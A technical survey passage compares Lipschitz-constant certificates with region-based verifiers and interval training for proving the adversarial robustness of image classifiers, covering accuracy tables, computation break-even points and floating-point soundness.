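The product certified more images than β-CROWN on eight of the nine networks, though on one of these it led by only one percentage point (36.5 against 35.5 percent). β-CROWN did better on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, where it certified 36 percent of images and the product certified 29 percent. Branch-and-bound can tighten loose bounds when there are few unstable neurons to split.

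These are L2 results, and they imply little about L-infinity safety. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean ball of radius 8/255 contains an L-infinity ball of radius only 0.00057, about a seventh of one brightness step. The L2 results cannot be compared with the L-infinity benchmark of Li and colleagues, although that benchmark also used a radius of 8/255.

SDP-CROWN loses precision when a weight matrix stretches the ball unevenly. The ball becomes a tilted ellipsoid, and the method encloses it in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which may be far too wide in the directions where the true shape is narrow. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape. It describes the values entering a layer as the exact image, under that layer's weights, of a shape that encloses the previous layer's outputs. It also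 lets the verifier choose the slopes of the linear bound freely. Solving this exactly would require a large semidefinite program, so the method replaces the program's main condition with a stricter one that is quick to check. On ConvLarge this certified 66.5 percent of the images, and 70.5 percent with branch-and-bound, at an average of 14 seconds each.

Their tests include five networks trained without any limit on the layer norms. Some of these have the same architecture as the networks with small norms, which makes the effect of training easier to see:

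| Architecture and training | Layer-norm product | Euclidean radius | Certified by product | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image with branch-and-bound | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small norms | 1.14 | 0.3 | 77.5% | 16.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 1,132 | 0.15 | 0% | 29.5% | 42% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 514 | 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
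| CIFAR-10, small norms | 0.99 | 24/255 | 39% | 20% | 49% | 54% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 325 | 8/255 | 0% | 24% | 34.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 632 | 32/255 | 0% | 12.5% | 9% | 49% | 63.5% |

The plain product certified nothing on any of the five unrestricted networks, so β-CROWN was ahead again. With a product of 1,132, certifying a radius of 0.15 requires a margin of roughly 170. Reversing the order therefore requires small layer norms as well as a change of norm.

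Most of the percentages can't be used to compare training methods directly, because the radii differ between rows. One comparison is possible for MNIST at a radius of 0.25, where the adversarially trained network has a certified accuracy of 96.5 percent. The network with small norms classifies only 87.5 percent of the images correctly, so its certified accuracy can't exceed that. With a good enough verifier, this adversarially trained network is the better choice, although its layer-norm product is 450 times as large. The result depends on the method used to reduce the norms, which lowered accuracy a lot.

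The two papers report conflicting results for the small MNIST network with two hidden layers. In *SDP-CROWN*, a slow semidefinite method certifies 53 percent of the images at a radius of 1. For the same network and radius, Chiu and colleagues use attacks to show that at most 50.5 percent of the images can be certified. If both papers used the same 200 images, at least one of these results is wrong.

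### How training makes the constant useful

Multiplying a network's last layer by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the certified radius does not change. Ordinary training rewards the larger margin but does not penalise the larger constant. A margin-based loss removes this incentive by training on $g_j(x) - \varepsilon L_j$, the margin minus the amount the certificate subtracts, so training has to raise the margin relative to the constant. Leino used one such method, GloRo, in his experiments.

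*SDP-CROWN* uses a simpler recipe. It trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second from scratch to reproduce the first network's outputs, with a penalty that keeps the layer norms small.

A stricter approach builds the limit into the architecture. If every layer has a Euclidean norm of at most 1, so does the product, and the margin gives the radius without any further estimate of the constant. Keeping the network expressive is difficult, however. The function $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but writing it as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ gives two layers of norm $\sqrt2$ and a product of 2. The MinMax activation function instead takes values in pairs and returns the larger and the smaller of each pair. Given $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, it returns $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $|x|$. Both layers now have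 norm 1, so their product equals the Lipschitz constant of $|x|$.

MinMax only reorders its inputs, so it preserves the length of the gradient, whereas an inactive ReLU removes part of the gradient. Orthogonal weight matrices also preserve length. In a network that combines MinMax with orthogonal weights, the largest growth at one layer can continue through the next, as the norm product assumes. Leino notes that the most successful Lipschitz-based training methods use MinMax or a close variant.

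Even so, a tight constant does not guarantee a tight radius. On the MNIST network with a product of 1.14, the product certified 77.5 percent of the images at a radius of 0.3, LipSDP's smaller constant certified 78.5 percent, and the affine-image method with branch-and-bound certified 84.5 percent. LipSDP therefore closed only one point of the seven-point gap. LipSDP ignores biases, so the true constant may be smaller than its bound, which could explain some of the remaining gap. The shape of the decision boundary is another possible cause.

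### The argument from corners

The limitation that Leino found for ReLU networks under Euclidean distance also applies to MinMax networks, because they too are piecewise linear. Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the edge of the certified set is a level curve of the margin. That curve is made of flat pieces, so it cannot match the edge of the robust set, which is curved around a corner of the decision boundary.

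Suppose the margin is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a decision boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. At (0.8, 0.8) the certificate proves a radius of 0.8, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, 1.13 away. For the maximum of $d$ inputs, the distance to the boundary is $\sqrt d$ times the certified radius at any point whose coordinates are equal and positive.

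Leino also compares volumes in the cube of side $\varepsilon$ next to the corner. The certificate accepts no point inside this cube, although only the points within $\varepsilon$ of the corner are unsafe at that radius. Those points fill 79 percent of the square in two dimensions but 0.25 percent of the cube in ten, so almost every point in the ten-dimensional cube is robust but uncertified.

More neurons can round off the level curves. Leino generated two-dimensional data around such a corner, which a network with two hidden neurons could separate while keeping every point a safe distance from the boundary. A trained network needed 200 hidden neurons to certify nearly all the points. With 20, it certified more points than the minimal network but still missed some. Leino doubts that adding neurons is a good general solution, because training rounds off the curves only near training images,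 and a test image near another corner may remain uncertified. He proposes smooth activation functions instead, so that the level curves would not have to be made of flat pieces.

The experiment shows that corners can be hard to certify, but it has only two inputs and does not measure how often images lie near sharp corners in a trained network. Leino notes that networks with too few neurons tended to learn a blunter corner, so in practice the difficulty may appear as lower accuracy instead of robust images without certificates.

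His argument also has less force against region methods. He proves that exact local Lipschitz constants share the limitation, and he suggests that Fast-Lin does too. On his own corner, however, linear bounds do better. Write the margin as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with $x_2$ carried by a neuron that stays on. For a positive input $(a, b)$, a lower line of slope $k$ gives a margin of at least

$$k a + (1-k) b - r\sqrt{k^2 + (1-k)^2}$$

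within Euclidean distance $r$. With $k = a/(a+b)$, this stays positive up to $r = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, the exact distance to the corner. α-CROWN can find that slope, so it can prove the full radius at every positive input, and the edge of the certified set is a curve even though the network is piecewise linear. Fast-Lin's fixed slope also proves the full 1.13 at (0.8, 0.8).

This difficulty does not arise for L-infinity perturbations, though Lipschitz networks have a different problem there. The points at a fixed L-infinity distance from a piecewise linear boundary also form flat pieces. The L-infinity distance from (0.8, 0.8) to this boundary is 0.8, which is exactly the radius the certificate proves.

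### Why small layer norms certify little under L-infinity

An L-infinity norm of at most 1 means that the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to at most 1. A neuron that has to respond to many inputs can therefore respond only weakly to each. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem based on this limit for networks that combine such layers with activation functions applied to each neuron separately.

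Let the inputs be $d$ zeros and ones, and let the network decide whether any of them is 1. Start from all zeros and switch on one input at a time. For a first-layer neuron, the changes caused by the $d$ different switches add up to at most 1 in absolute value, because its weights do. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these neurons with weights that again add up to at most 1, so the same limit applies to it, and to each score at the end. With two scores, at least one switch therefore changes the margin by no more than $2/d$. The decision has to change at that switch, so the margin is at most $1/d$ on one side of it. Each score can move by $\varepsilon$, which means the certified radius is half the margin:

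$$r \le \frac{1}{2d}.$$

For 784 inputs, the limit is 0.00064. Yet the two classes are an L-infinity distance of 1 apart, and the paper that proves the limit also shows that some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a radius of 0.5 at every point. The paper proves the same limit for every non-constant rule that depends only on how many inputs are 1.

The limit comes from bounding each layer separately. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has an L-infinity constant of 1, but the two layers of the ReLU version above each have a norm of 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem might not apply to a network whose constant comes from a better method. GeoLIP is a candidate, but its bound takes more computation.

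MinMax networks can avoid it too, but only if they are deep. Some functions of $d$ binary inputs require a depth proportional to $d$, and earlier work used at most four layers because deeper networks were hard to train. On MNIST, a MinMax network certified 79 percent of images at L-infinity radius 0.1 and 2 percent at 0.3.

### Distance neurons and SortNet

An L-infinity-distance neuron replaces the weighted sum with a distance:

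$$y = \lVert x - w \rVert_\infty + b .$$

Changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the distance to the fixed point $w$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Every neuron therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does any network built from them. A change in a single input can still change a neuron's output by the same amount. For example, if every entry of $w$ is $-c$ and $b = -c$, with $c$ large enough, the output is the largest input. Two layers of such neurons can compute any function of zeros and ones.

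SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues propose, uses more than the largest value. Each neuron adds its own biases to the inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them up, giving the $i$-th value the weight $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$. If $\rho = 0.5$ and the sorted values are 5, 3 and 1, the output is $2.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 3.375$. With $\rho = 0$, only the largest value counts, which gives the distance neuron again. Sorting is slow, so training instead keeps each value at random with probability $1-\rho$ and takes the largest of those kept. The average result equals the weighted sum.

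At an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet certified 40.39 percent of the test images, while the best interval-trained network in the 2022 comparison certified 34.97 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggested that designing Lipschitz networks might be a better way to certify L-infinity robustness than devising relaxations for other networks.

### The rival: training with intervals

Interval-based training pushes the box around each training image through the network and computes the loss from the worst margins the intervals allow. This favours weights for which the intervals are tight. Training on this loss alone reduces accuracy, so newer methods soften it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss at an adversarial example. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. Neither loss proves that the network is safe, so a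 sound verifier has to check it after training.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024; published 2025) used such methods to retrain networks with one convolutional architecture and careful tuning, then checked them all with the complete verifier MN-BaB. The table compares their best interval-based result with SortNet's best result for the same dataset and L-infinity radius. The attack limits show how many images each network classified correctly throughout an attack.

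| Dataset and radius | SortNet, certified | SortNet, attack limit | Interval-based, certified | Interval-based, attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% | 98.21% | 98.52% (TAPS) | 98.58% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 94.64% | 93.95% (TAPS) | 94.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 57.83% | 64.41% (MTL-IBP) | 67.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 41.50% | 35.41% (MTL-IBP) | 36.02% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 21.57% | 27.73% (MTL-IBP) | 28.49% |

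SortNet leads only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by five percentage points and with about the same accuracy on unchanged images. The interval-based networks lead by small amounts on MNIST and by 7.5 and 9.6 points in the other two rows. SortNet's results at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet come from a hybrid with two ordinary layers at the end, certified with intervals. The comparison also favours the interval-based methods because Mao and colleagues tuned them extensively but did not retrain SortNet.

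Researchers have since continued to train with intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines the interval loss with a second loss, which trains the network's outputs on adversarial examples to match an adversarially trained teacher's outputs on the unchanged images. The paper reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks, but SortNet is not a ReLU network, so the claim does not cover it.

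Melis and colleagues also state that training with tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with intervals. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly as the weights change. The benchmark supports only a weaker version of their claim. An interval-based method did best in all five settings, but CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the last step, certified more images than plain interval training in three of them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 57.11 percent of images, compared with 55.99 percent for plain interval training.

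### How much is the certificate and how much the training

The attack limits help separate the effect of the network from that of the certificate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even a perfect verifier could certify at most 36.02 percent of the images for the MTL-IBP network, less than the 40.39 percent certified for SortNet. SortNet's lead there must come from its architecture and training. At 2/255, a perfect verifier could certify at most 57.83 percent for SortNet, so the interval-based lead also comes from the network. The same holds for TinyImageNet and for MNIST at 0.1. MNIST at 0.3 is the only case where the difference is small enough for SortNet's certificate to explain it.

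SortNet's result is also not evidence that Lipschitz certificates prove larger radii than region methods. Intervals can pass through its neurons too, and the radius they prove is always at least as large as the one from the layer-by-layer constant, for the same reason as in ReLU networks. For SortNet, that constant gives a radius of half the margin.

For networks trained adversarially without intervals, the bottleneck is instead proving robustness. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH* withstood attacks on 72.41 percent of the images, more than any network trained with intervals, but MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network trained with MTL-IBP, which uses intervals, withstood attacks on about five percentage points fewer images but was provably robust on 64.41 percent.

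For Euclidean perturbations, testing several certificates on the same network shows how much the certificate contributes. On ConvLarge, replacing the norm product with the affine-image method and branch-and-bound raised certified accuracy from 47.5 to 70.5 percent. But the norm product would have certified nothing if training had not kept the norms small.

Fully separating the effect of the certificate from that of training would require testing every combination of the two. Researchers would train one convolutional architecture with four objectives (ordinary, adversarial, interval-based and margin-based with a Lipschitz penalty), tune each with the same effort, and do the same for SortNet where the objective allows it. They would then run the norm product, a direct L-infinity constant such as GeoLIP's, intervals, α-CROWN and a complete verifier on every network, using the same images and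 recording a radius for each image. Comparing certificates on one network would show the effect of the certificate, and comparing objectives under one certificate would show the effect of training. For L-infinity, the most informative missing results are a good Lipschitz constant for an interval-trained network and a complete verifier's radii for SortNet.

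## When a reusable constant is worth its smaller radius

Whether reusing a global Lipschitz constant makes up for its smaller radius depends on how long each computation takes, how many inputs there are and how large a radius the task requires.

### The break-even point

Suppose the constant takes $T$ seconds to compute, and each certificate then takes $s$ seconds, mostly for running the network to get its scores. A verifier takes $t$ seconds per call and needs $k$ calls per input. For $N$ inputs, the costs are $T + Ns$ and $Nkt$, so the constant is cheaper when

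$$N > \frac{T}{kt - s} \approx \frac{T}{kt}.$$

The approximation assumes that $s$ is small compared with $kt$. The formula also accounts only for computation, and a certificate whose radius is too small is useless however little computation it takes.

Yang and colleagues report times for both methods on their MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons. LipSDP took 608 seconds to compute the constant, and the symbolic analysis of one image took 643 seconds. The second figure is probably the total for six calls, one for each brightness tolerance from 0.1 to 0.6. The paper doesn't state this, but the same table lists 15,823 seconds for the verifier Planet on a smaller network, which suggests the times are totals because each run was limited to one hour. A single symbolic call would then take about 107 seconds on average. These calls let only bright pixels change. An L-infinity ball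 lets all 784 pixels vary, so a call for one might take longer.

At 107 seconds per call, a nine-call search takes 16 minutes per image, so computing the Lipschitz constant takes less time even for a single image. If each image is checked at only one fixed radius, computing the constant takes less total time once there are six or more images.

With a current GPU verifier, the constant must be reused on far more images before it saves time. Singh and colleagues timed DeepPoly on an MNIST network of nearly the same size, using an A100 GPU and batches of 100 images. Their system, Scepter, took 0.212 milliseconds per image, while auto_LiRPA, an existing library for linear bounds, took 3.09 milliseconds. The table shows roughly how many images it takes to make up for the 608 seconds spent computing the constant.

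| Verifier | Time per call | Images, nine-call search | Images, one fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODeep, symbolic propagation | 107 s | 1 | 6 |
| auto_LiRPA, DeepPoly | 3.09 ms | 22,000 | 197,000 |
| Scepter, DeepPoly | 0.212 ms | 319,000 | 2.9 million |

At Scepter's speed, nine calls for each of the 70,000 MNIST images take a little over two minutes, so the verifier would finish the whole dataset before LipSDP returned its constant. However, Scepter must first generate a program for the architecture. If that takes $C$ seconds, the break-even point falls to $(T - C)/(kt)$.

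The comparison puts the constant at a disadvantage because the 608 seconds come from an older paper and older software. If a newer method were a hundred times as fast, the break-even points in the last row would fall to about 3,200 and 29,000 images. But 608 seconds is the time to compute only one constant, for the whole score vector. Computing a separate LipSDP constant for each of the 45 pairs of classes would multiply every break-even point by 45.

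Norm products avoid this extra computation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) computes one product of the norms of all layers except the last. For each pair of classes, it then multiplies that product by the Euclidean length of the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. All 45 constants therefore take little more computation than one, and the break-even point is close to zero. Whether the constants are worth using then depends on whether the radius they prove is large enough.

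For the nine-layer network, using the Lipschitz constant takes less computation than symbolic propagation even for a single image, but this may not help. If the task requires safety against a change of one brightness step, or about 0.0039, the constant certifies none of the three test images, because their Lipschitz radii were at most 0.0024. Symbolic propagation certifies at least two of them.

### PRODeep's batch test

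Yang and colleagues also tested the constant on a large batch of images, where reuse helps most. For each of six small networks with tanh or sigmoid activations and at most 50 hidden neurons, they checked 10,000 randomly chosen MNIST images at twenty L-infinity radii. Computing the constant took 22 to 45 seconds per network, and the 200,000 checks took another 3 to 14 seconds, for a total of 25 to 59 seconds.

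The paper reports that the method verified a substantial number of cases, but it gives inconsistent radii. The plot of the results runs from 0.002 to 0.020, while the caption of the timing table lists twenty values from 0.01 to 0.2. The largest radius is therefore about five brightness steps according to the plot and about fifty according to the caption.

The plot is probably right. For one of the tanh networks, which has a constant of 37.4, certifying a radius of 0.2 would require a margin of 133 under the paper's conversion and 296 under the correct one. A radius of 0.02 would require margins of 13 and 30, respectively. Those are much closer to the margins implied by the paper's radii for its smallest ReLU network, which are about 7 to 8.5 under the paper's conversion and 15 to 19 under the correct one.

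PRODeep's symbolic method would have taken far longer on the same batch of 10,000 images, about 30 hours. Each call took about 2.2 seconds on a ReLU network with 60 hidden neurons, again assuming that the published time covers six calls, and a binary search through twenty ordered radii needs up to five calls per image.

Scepter removes most of this difference too. On a ReLU network with 110 neurons, its DeepPoly analysis takes 0.03 milliseconds per image, so 50,000 calls would take 1.5 seconds. PRODeep took longer than that just to check the radii after computing the constant. The networks and hardware differ, but the batch test is no longer good evidence that small networks need a reusable constant.

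### Using the constant as a filter

A filter leaves the verifier only the inputs that the constant fails to certify. If a share $p$ of the inputs passes at the required radius, the total cost with one verifier call per remaining input is

$$T + Ns + (1-p)Nt .$$

The filter saves time when $N(pt - s) > T$. If $s$ is negligible, the fraction of time saved approaches $p$ as the number of inputs grows. If $pt$ is smaller than $s$, the filter saves no time, however many inputs there are.

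If 30 percent of the images pass the filter on the nine-layer network, the filter saves time with PRODeep's symbolic method from the 19th image onward. For 10,000 images, it would cut the total from 298 hours to about 209. Scepter takes only about two seconds for the same 10,000 calls, so a filter that takes ten minutes to prepare would add time.

A filter can still save a lot of time when the verifier is slow and the constant is quick to compute. For ConvLarge, the CIFAR-10 network from the Euclidean tests, the product of the layer norms certified 95 of 200 images in 1.2 seconds altogether, while SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image. Running SDP-CROWN on only the other 105 images would cut its total time from about four hours to just over two. Attacks can reduce the number further, because 55 of the images were misclassified or had an adversarial example within the radius. Verifying the remaining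 50 would take about an hour, plus the time for the attacks.

With a complete verifier, the share of time saved may be smaller than the share of images that pass the filter. Images with large margins are the most likely to pass, and the verifier would often have verified them quickly anyway.

A radius search still has to run on every image, but it can start from the Lipschitz radius, which is already proven. The user can double that radius until the verifier rejects it, then bisect the last interval. At the first test image of the nine-layer network, the Lipschitz radius was 0.0024 and the symbolic radius was 0.007. The verifier would accept 0.0048 and reject 0.0096, and three more calls would narrow the interval to 0.0006, for a total of five calls instead of the ordinary search's nine. If the Lipschitz radius is many orders of magnitude too small, doubling takes longer than the ordinary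 search.

### Certifying each input at run time

A deployed system receives inputs that nobody could have verified in advance. If it needs a certificate before acting, the delay per input matters more than the total computation time. The constant can be computed before the system starts, so $T$ adds nothing to that delay.

The network computes its scores anyway, and the certificate then requires only a few arithmetic operations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks built to have a known Lipschitz bound, describes a single forward pass as the least computation currently known to give such a guarantee.

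The certifier of Tobler and colleagues computes the constants in a first stage. The second stage receives only the scores and the required radius. It doesn't need the input, because the proof covers every input that could have produced those scores. The second stage is also small enough for a machine-checked proof of its code. Tobler and colleagues consider many region-based verifiers too complex for such a proof to be practical.

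In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured a certifier of this kind that also accounts for rounding errors. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray used it to certify the entire 500,000-entry test set of HIGGS, a tabular dataset. On the image networks, it was more than ten times as fast as GPUPoly, a region-based verifier that also accounts for rounding. These certificates are for Euclidean changes, which suit a Lipschitz constant better than L-infinity changes do.

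Because Lipschitz certificates take little computation, they are also possible for tasks with many decisions per image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses Lipschitz networks for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and reports the first certified segmentation compatible with real-time use. Its networks perform less well than the best networks certified by randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of each input. The paper describes the two approaches as opposite ends of a trade-off between performance and computing time.

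Region-based verifiers can be fast enough for some run-time uses as well. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. Singh and colleagues measured these times per image with Scepter:

| Network | Neurons | Intervals | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine layers of 200 | 1,610 | 0.03 ms | 0.21 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.52 ms | 16 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,080 | 79 ms | 8.0 s |
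| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 2.94 million | 129 ms | 190 s |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 13.6 million | 2.4 s | 909 s |

DeepPoly meets the 33-millisecond limit on the first network, where a whole batch of 100 images takes 21 milliseconds. The 16-millisecond figure for ConvBig is an average over batches of ten, so a single frame may take longer. On ResNet18, DeepPoly takes about 240 times the limit, and intervals also exceed it.

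The constant therefore saves the most time on large networks, but the radius it proves for them is often too small to be useful. Large networks are also hard for region methods. Singh and colleagues tested ResNet50 and VGG-16 at radii of 0.00004 and 0.000075, about a hundredth and a fiftieth of a brightness step. Certifying a large network at run time, at a useful radius, usually requires training it for small constants from the start.

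### What verifiers can reuse

The break-even formula treats every verifier call as new work, but several methods reuse results from earlier calls. Some reuse them across images, some across radii, and some after the network changes.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reuses proofs on an unchanged network. Once the verifier has proved that every point in some shape at a hidden layer leads to the correct class, it can stop at that layer for any new region whose shape there lies inside the old one. This is most promising when many regions resemble each other, as with small patches at different positions in the same image. Two unrelated images of the same class may produce shapes too far apart for reuse.

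Binary search offers another chance for reuse, because all its boxes have the same centre. As a complete verifier splits neurons into cases, it finds combinations of on and off states that cannot lead to an adversarial example. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* records these combinations and passes them to later calls. A combination ruled out in a large box is also ruled out in any smaller box inside it. The reverse doesn't hold, so a call can reuse only what the verifier learned at larger radii.

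In a binary search, every earlier radius above the current one ended in a rejection or a timeout. The reused combinations therefore come from calls that didn't prove their box safe, so even an unsuccessful call can help the next one.

In a test on 1,000 MNIST images and a network from the verification competition, reuse cut the average time for a whole search from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. The number of images for which the search finished rose from 160 to 185, which still left more than 80 percent without a fully determined radius. A constant that took 608 seconds to compute would take less time than searching two images without reuse, or three with it. The difference is small because each search still takes minutes.

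*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses an earlier proof when the network itself changes. A branch-and-bound proof forms a tree whose leaves are the final cases. After a small change to the weights, the verifier starts with the leaves of the old tree and splits further only where a case no longer holds. If the old leaves still suffice, it skips every intermediate case and doesn't have to choose any new splits. A binary tree with 1,001 nodes has 501 leaves, so this cuts the number of bound computations by about half.

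Scepter shares no proofs between regions, but the program it generates for an architecture also works with new weights. A developer who keeps retraining the same architecture can therefore reuse the program, but needs a new Lipschitz constant for each new set of weights.

Reuse also helps when a verifier divides one region into many. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor. With the same splitting procedure, Scepter proved all 80 within 19 seconds each, while auto_LiRPA proved 12 within a 25-second limit. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million subregions per second. The user can use such a speedup to compute tighter bounds instead of finishing sooner, which a fixed global constant does not allow.

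Many tasks don't need a search. If a specification requires safety at a radius of 0.01, one verifier call per input is enough, so the break-even point is nine times as high as for a nine-call search. The constant still has an advantage when users need different radii for the same input, because one division gives a safe radius that each user can compare with the one they need.

### Matching the method to the task

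Once the required radius is set, a small trial can show whether a reusable constant can prove it. The user computes the margins for a hundred typical inputs and the product of the layer norms, then counts how many inputs these certify at that radius. If many are certified, the product already works as a certificate or a filter. If most miss by a factor of less than two, a tighter constant from LipSDP or a faster method may be worth the extra computation. If they miss by a factor of a thousand, going straight to a region method makes more sense, unless the network can be retrained.

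The number of inputs matters mainly when the constant takes a long time to compute. Inputs should be counted separately for each version of the network, because a constant computed for the old weights does not certify the new ones. Running LipSDP for ten minutes would waste time if a fast GPU verifier only has to check a few hundred images, but it can be worthwhile if the verifier is slow or new inputs keep arriving.

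Deeper networks take longer to verify and tend to have larger Lipschitz constants. DeepPoly takes minutes per image on the largest networks, which favours a reusable constant. But the constant of an ordinary deep network can be far too large to use, as PRODeep's tests showed, so quick computation is a reason to choose it only if training has kept it small.

For L-infinity changes, region methods are the natural first choice on small and medium-sized networks because they prove larger radii and now run in milliseconds. Even when there is only time for intervals, the simplest region method, they prove radii at least as large as the product of L-infinity norms does. For Euclidean changes on a network with small layer norms, it makes sense to try the norm product first, then use a tighter method such as SDP-CROWN on the inputs it fails to certify.

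Access to the weights can determine which method to use. A region method requires them for every input, whereas a Lipschitz certificate requires them only to compute the constant. A company could keep its network private and publish the constants, and users could then certify decisions from the scores alone. Probabilities from a standard softmax would also work, because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the margin between the two classes. But users cannot check the constants without the weights, and a single constant that is too small would make every certificate based on it unreliable.

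## Whether the proven radius holds for the program that runs

Most proofs of a safe radius treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network computes in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Single precision (float32) keeps 24 binary digits, so between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$ it can represent only even integers.

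Rounding can invalidate a certificate even for a network with one input and one hidden neuron. Let $h = \max(0, x + 2^{24})$, and let the two scores be $h - 2^{24}$ and 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the margin near $x = 1$ is $x - 0.5$ and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certified radius at $x = 1$ is 0.5. In float32, the program rounds $h$ down to $2^{24}$ at $x = 1$, so the first score is 0 and the second class wins. At the next float32 number above 1, it rounds $h$ up to $2^{24} + 2$, so the first score is 2 and the first class wins. The two inputs are about 0.0000001 apart, well within the certified radius.

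Using a larger Lipschitz constant does not solve this problem. Murray points out that the floating-point program has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its scores jump just as far between two nearly identical inputs as between two more distant ones. The certifier or verifier is also a program, so rounding affects its calculations too.

### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check code against a specification. They proved that if the certifier accepts a set of scores at a Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$, every input that produces those scores keeps its class under any change of length up to $\varepsilon$. The proof covers the code that computes the Lipschitz constants as well as the final comparison. It assumes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about matrix norms, and it applies to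 fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its results have no rounding error. But the specification also describes the network in real arithmetic, and Tobler and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds when the running network rounds.

The constants are products of layer norms. The usual way to compute such a norm, power iteration, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an invalid constant. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. It relies on

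$$\lVert M \rVert_2 = \lVert M^\top M \rVert_2^{1/2} \le \lVert M^\top M \rVert_F^{1/2},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Repeating the step tightens the bound. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, the Frobenius norm alone gives 2.236, one step gives 2.031 and two give 2.001. Power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives 1.58 and then 1.96.

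They ran the certifier on three small networks trained to have small constants:

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Time for the constants | Euclidean radius | Test images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 0.3 | 95.74% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 1,664 | 20 minutes | 0.25 | 83.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 19 hours | 0.141 | 46.12% |

Exact fractions cause most of the delay. Murray later ran Gram iteration in double precision (float64) with a proven allowance for rounding errors. This run took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network.

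### A short check and the constant behind it

Lipschitz certificates are arguably the easier kind to trust because the final check needs only one multiplication and one comparison per rival class. However, most of the proof consists of establishing the Lipschitz constant, and an error there affects every certificate.

Tobler and colleagues found such an error in the released code for GloRo, the training method that Leino used. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those of the next, which leaves the function essentially unchanged. The code added a small number to avoid dividing by zero, and with such small weights this made its Lipschitz constants far too small. It certified almost every test image at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The comparison step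 also wrongly accepted any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius.

Machine-checked proofs can protect against mistakes in the mathematics, which careful arithmetic does not. A proof checker would reject both the faulty lemma behind LipSDP's invalid Network mode and the faulty inequality in PRODeep's norm conversion.

Even LipSDP's valid modes can return a Lipschitz constant that is slightly too small, because the semidefinite solver works in floating point and stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance. For the function $\max(0, 3x) - \max(0, 2x - 100)$, the correct answer is $\rho = 9$, which gives a constant of 3. If the solver returns 8.9999, the constant is 2.99998, which is less than the function's steepest slope.

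The result can be repaired without solving the program again. Suppose the weights in $T$ are non-negative and the largest eigenvalue of LipSDP's matrix is at most $\delta$, where the inequality requires it to be at most zero. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the output then changes by at most

$$\sqrt{\rho + \delta\,(1 + \lVert W_1 \rVert_2^2)}$$

times the input change, because the hidden values change by at most $\lVert W_1\rVert_2$ times as much as the input. In the example, $\delta$ is about 0.00001 and $\lVert W_1\rVert_2^2$ is 13, so the repaired constant is 3.000007. The bound on the eigenvalue must itself allow for rounding.

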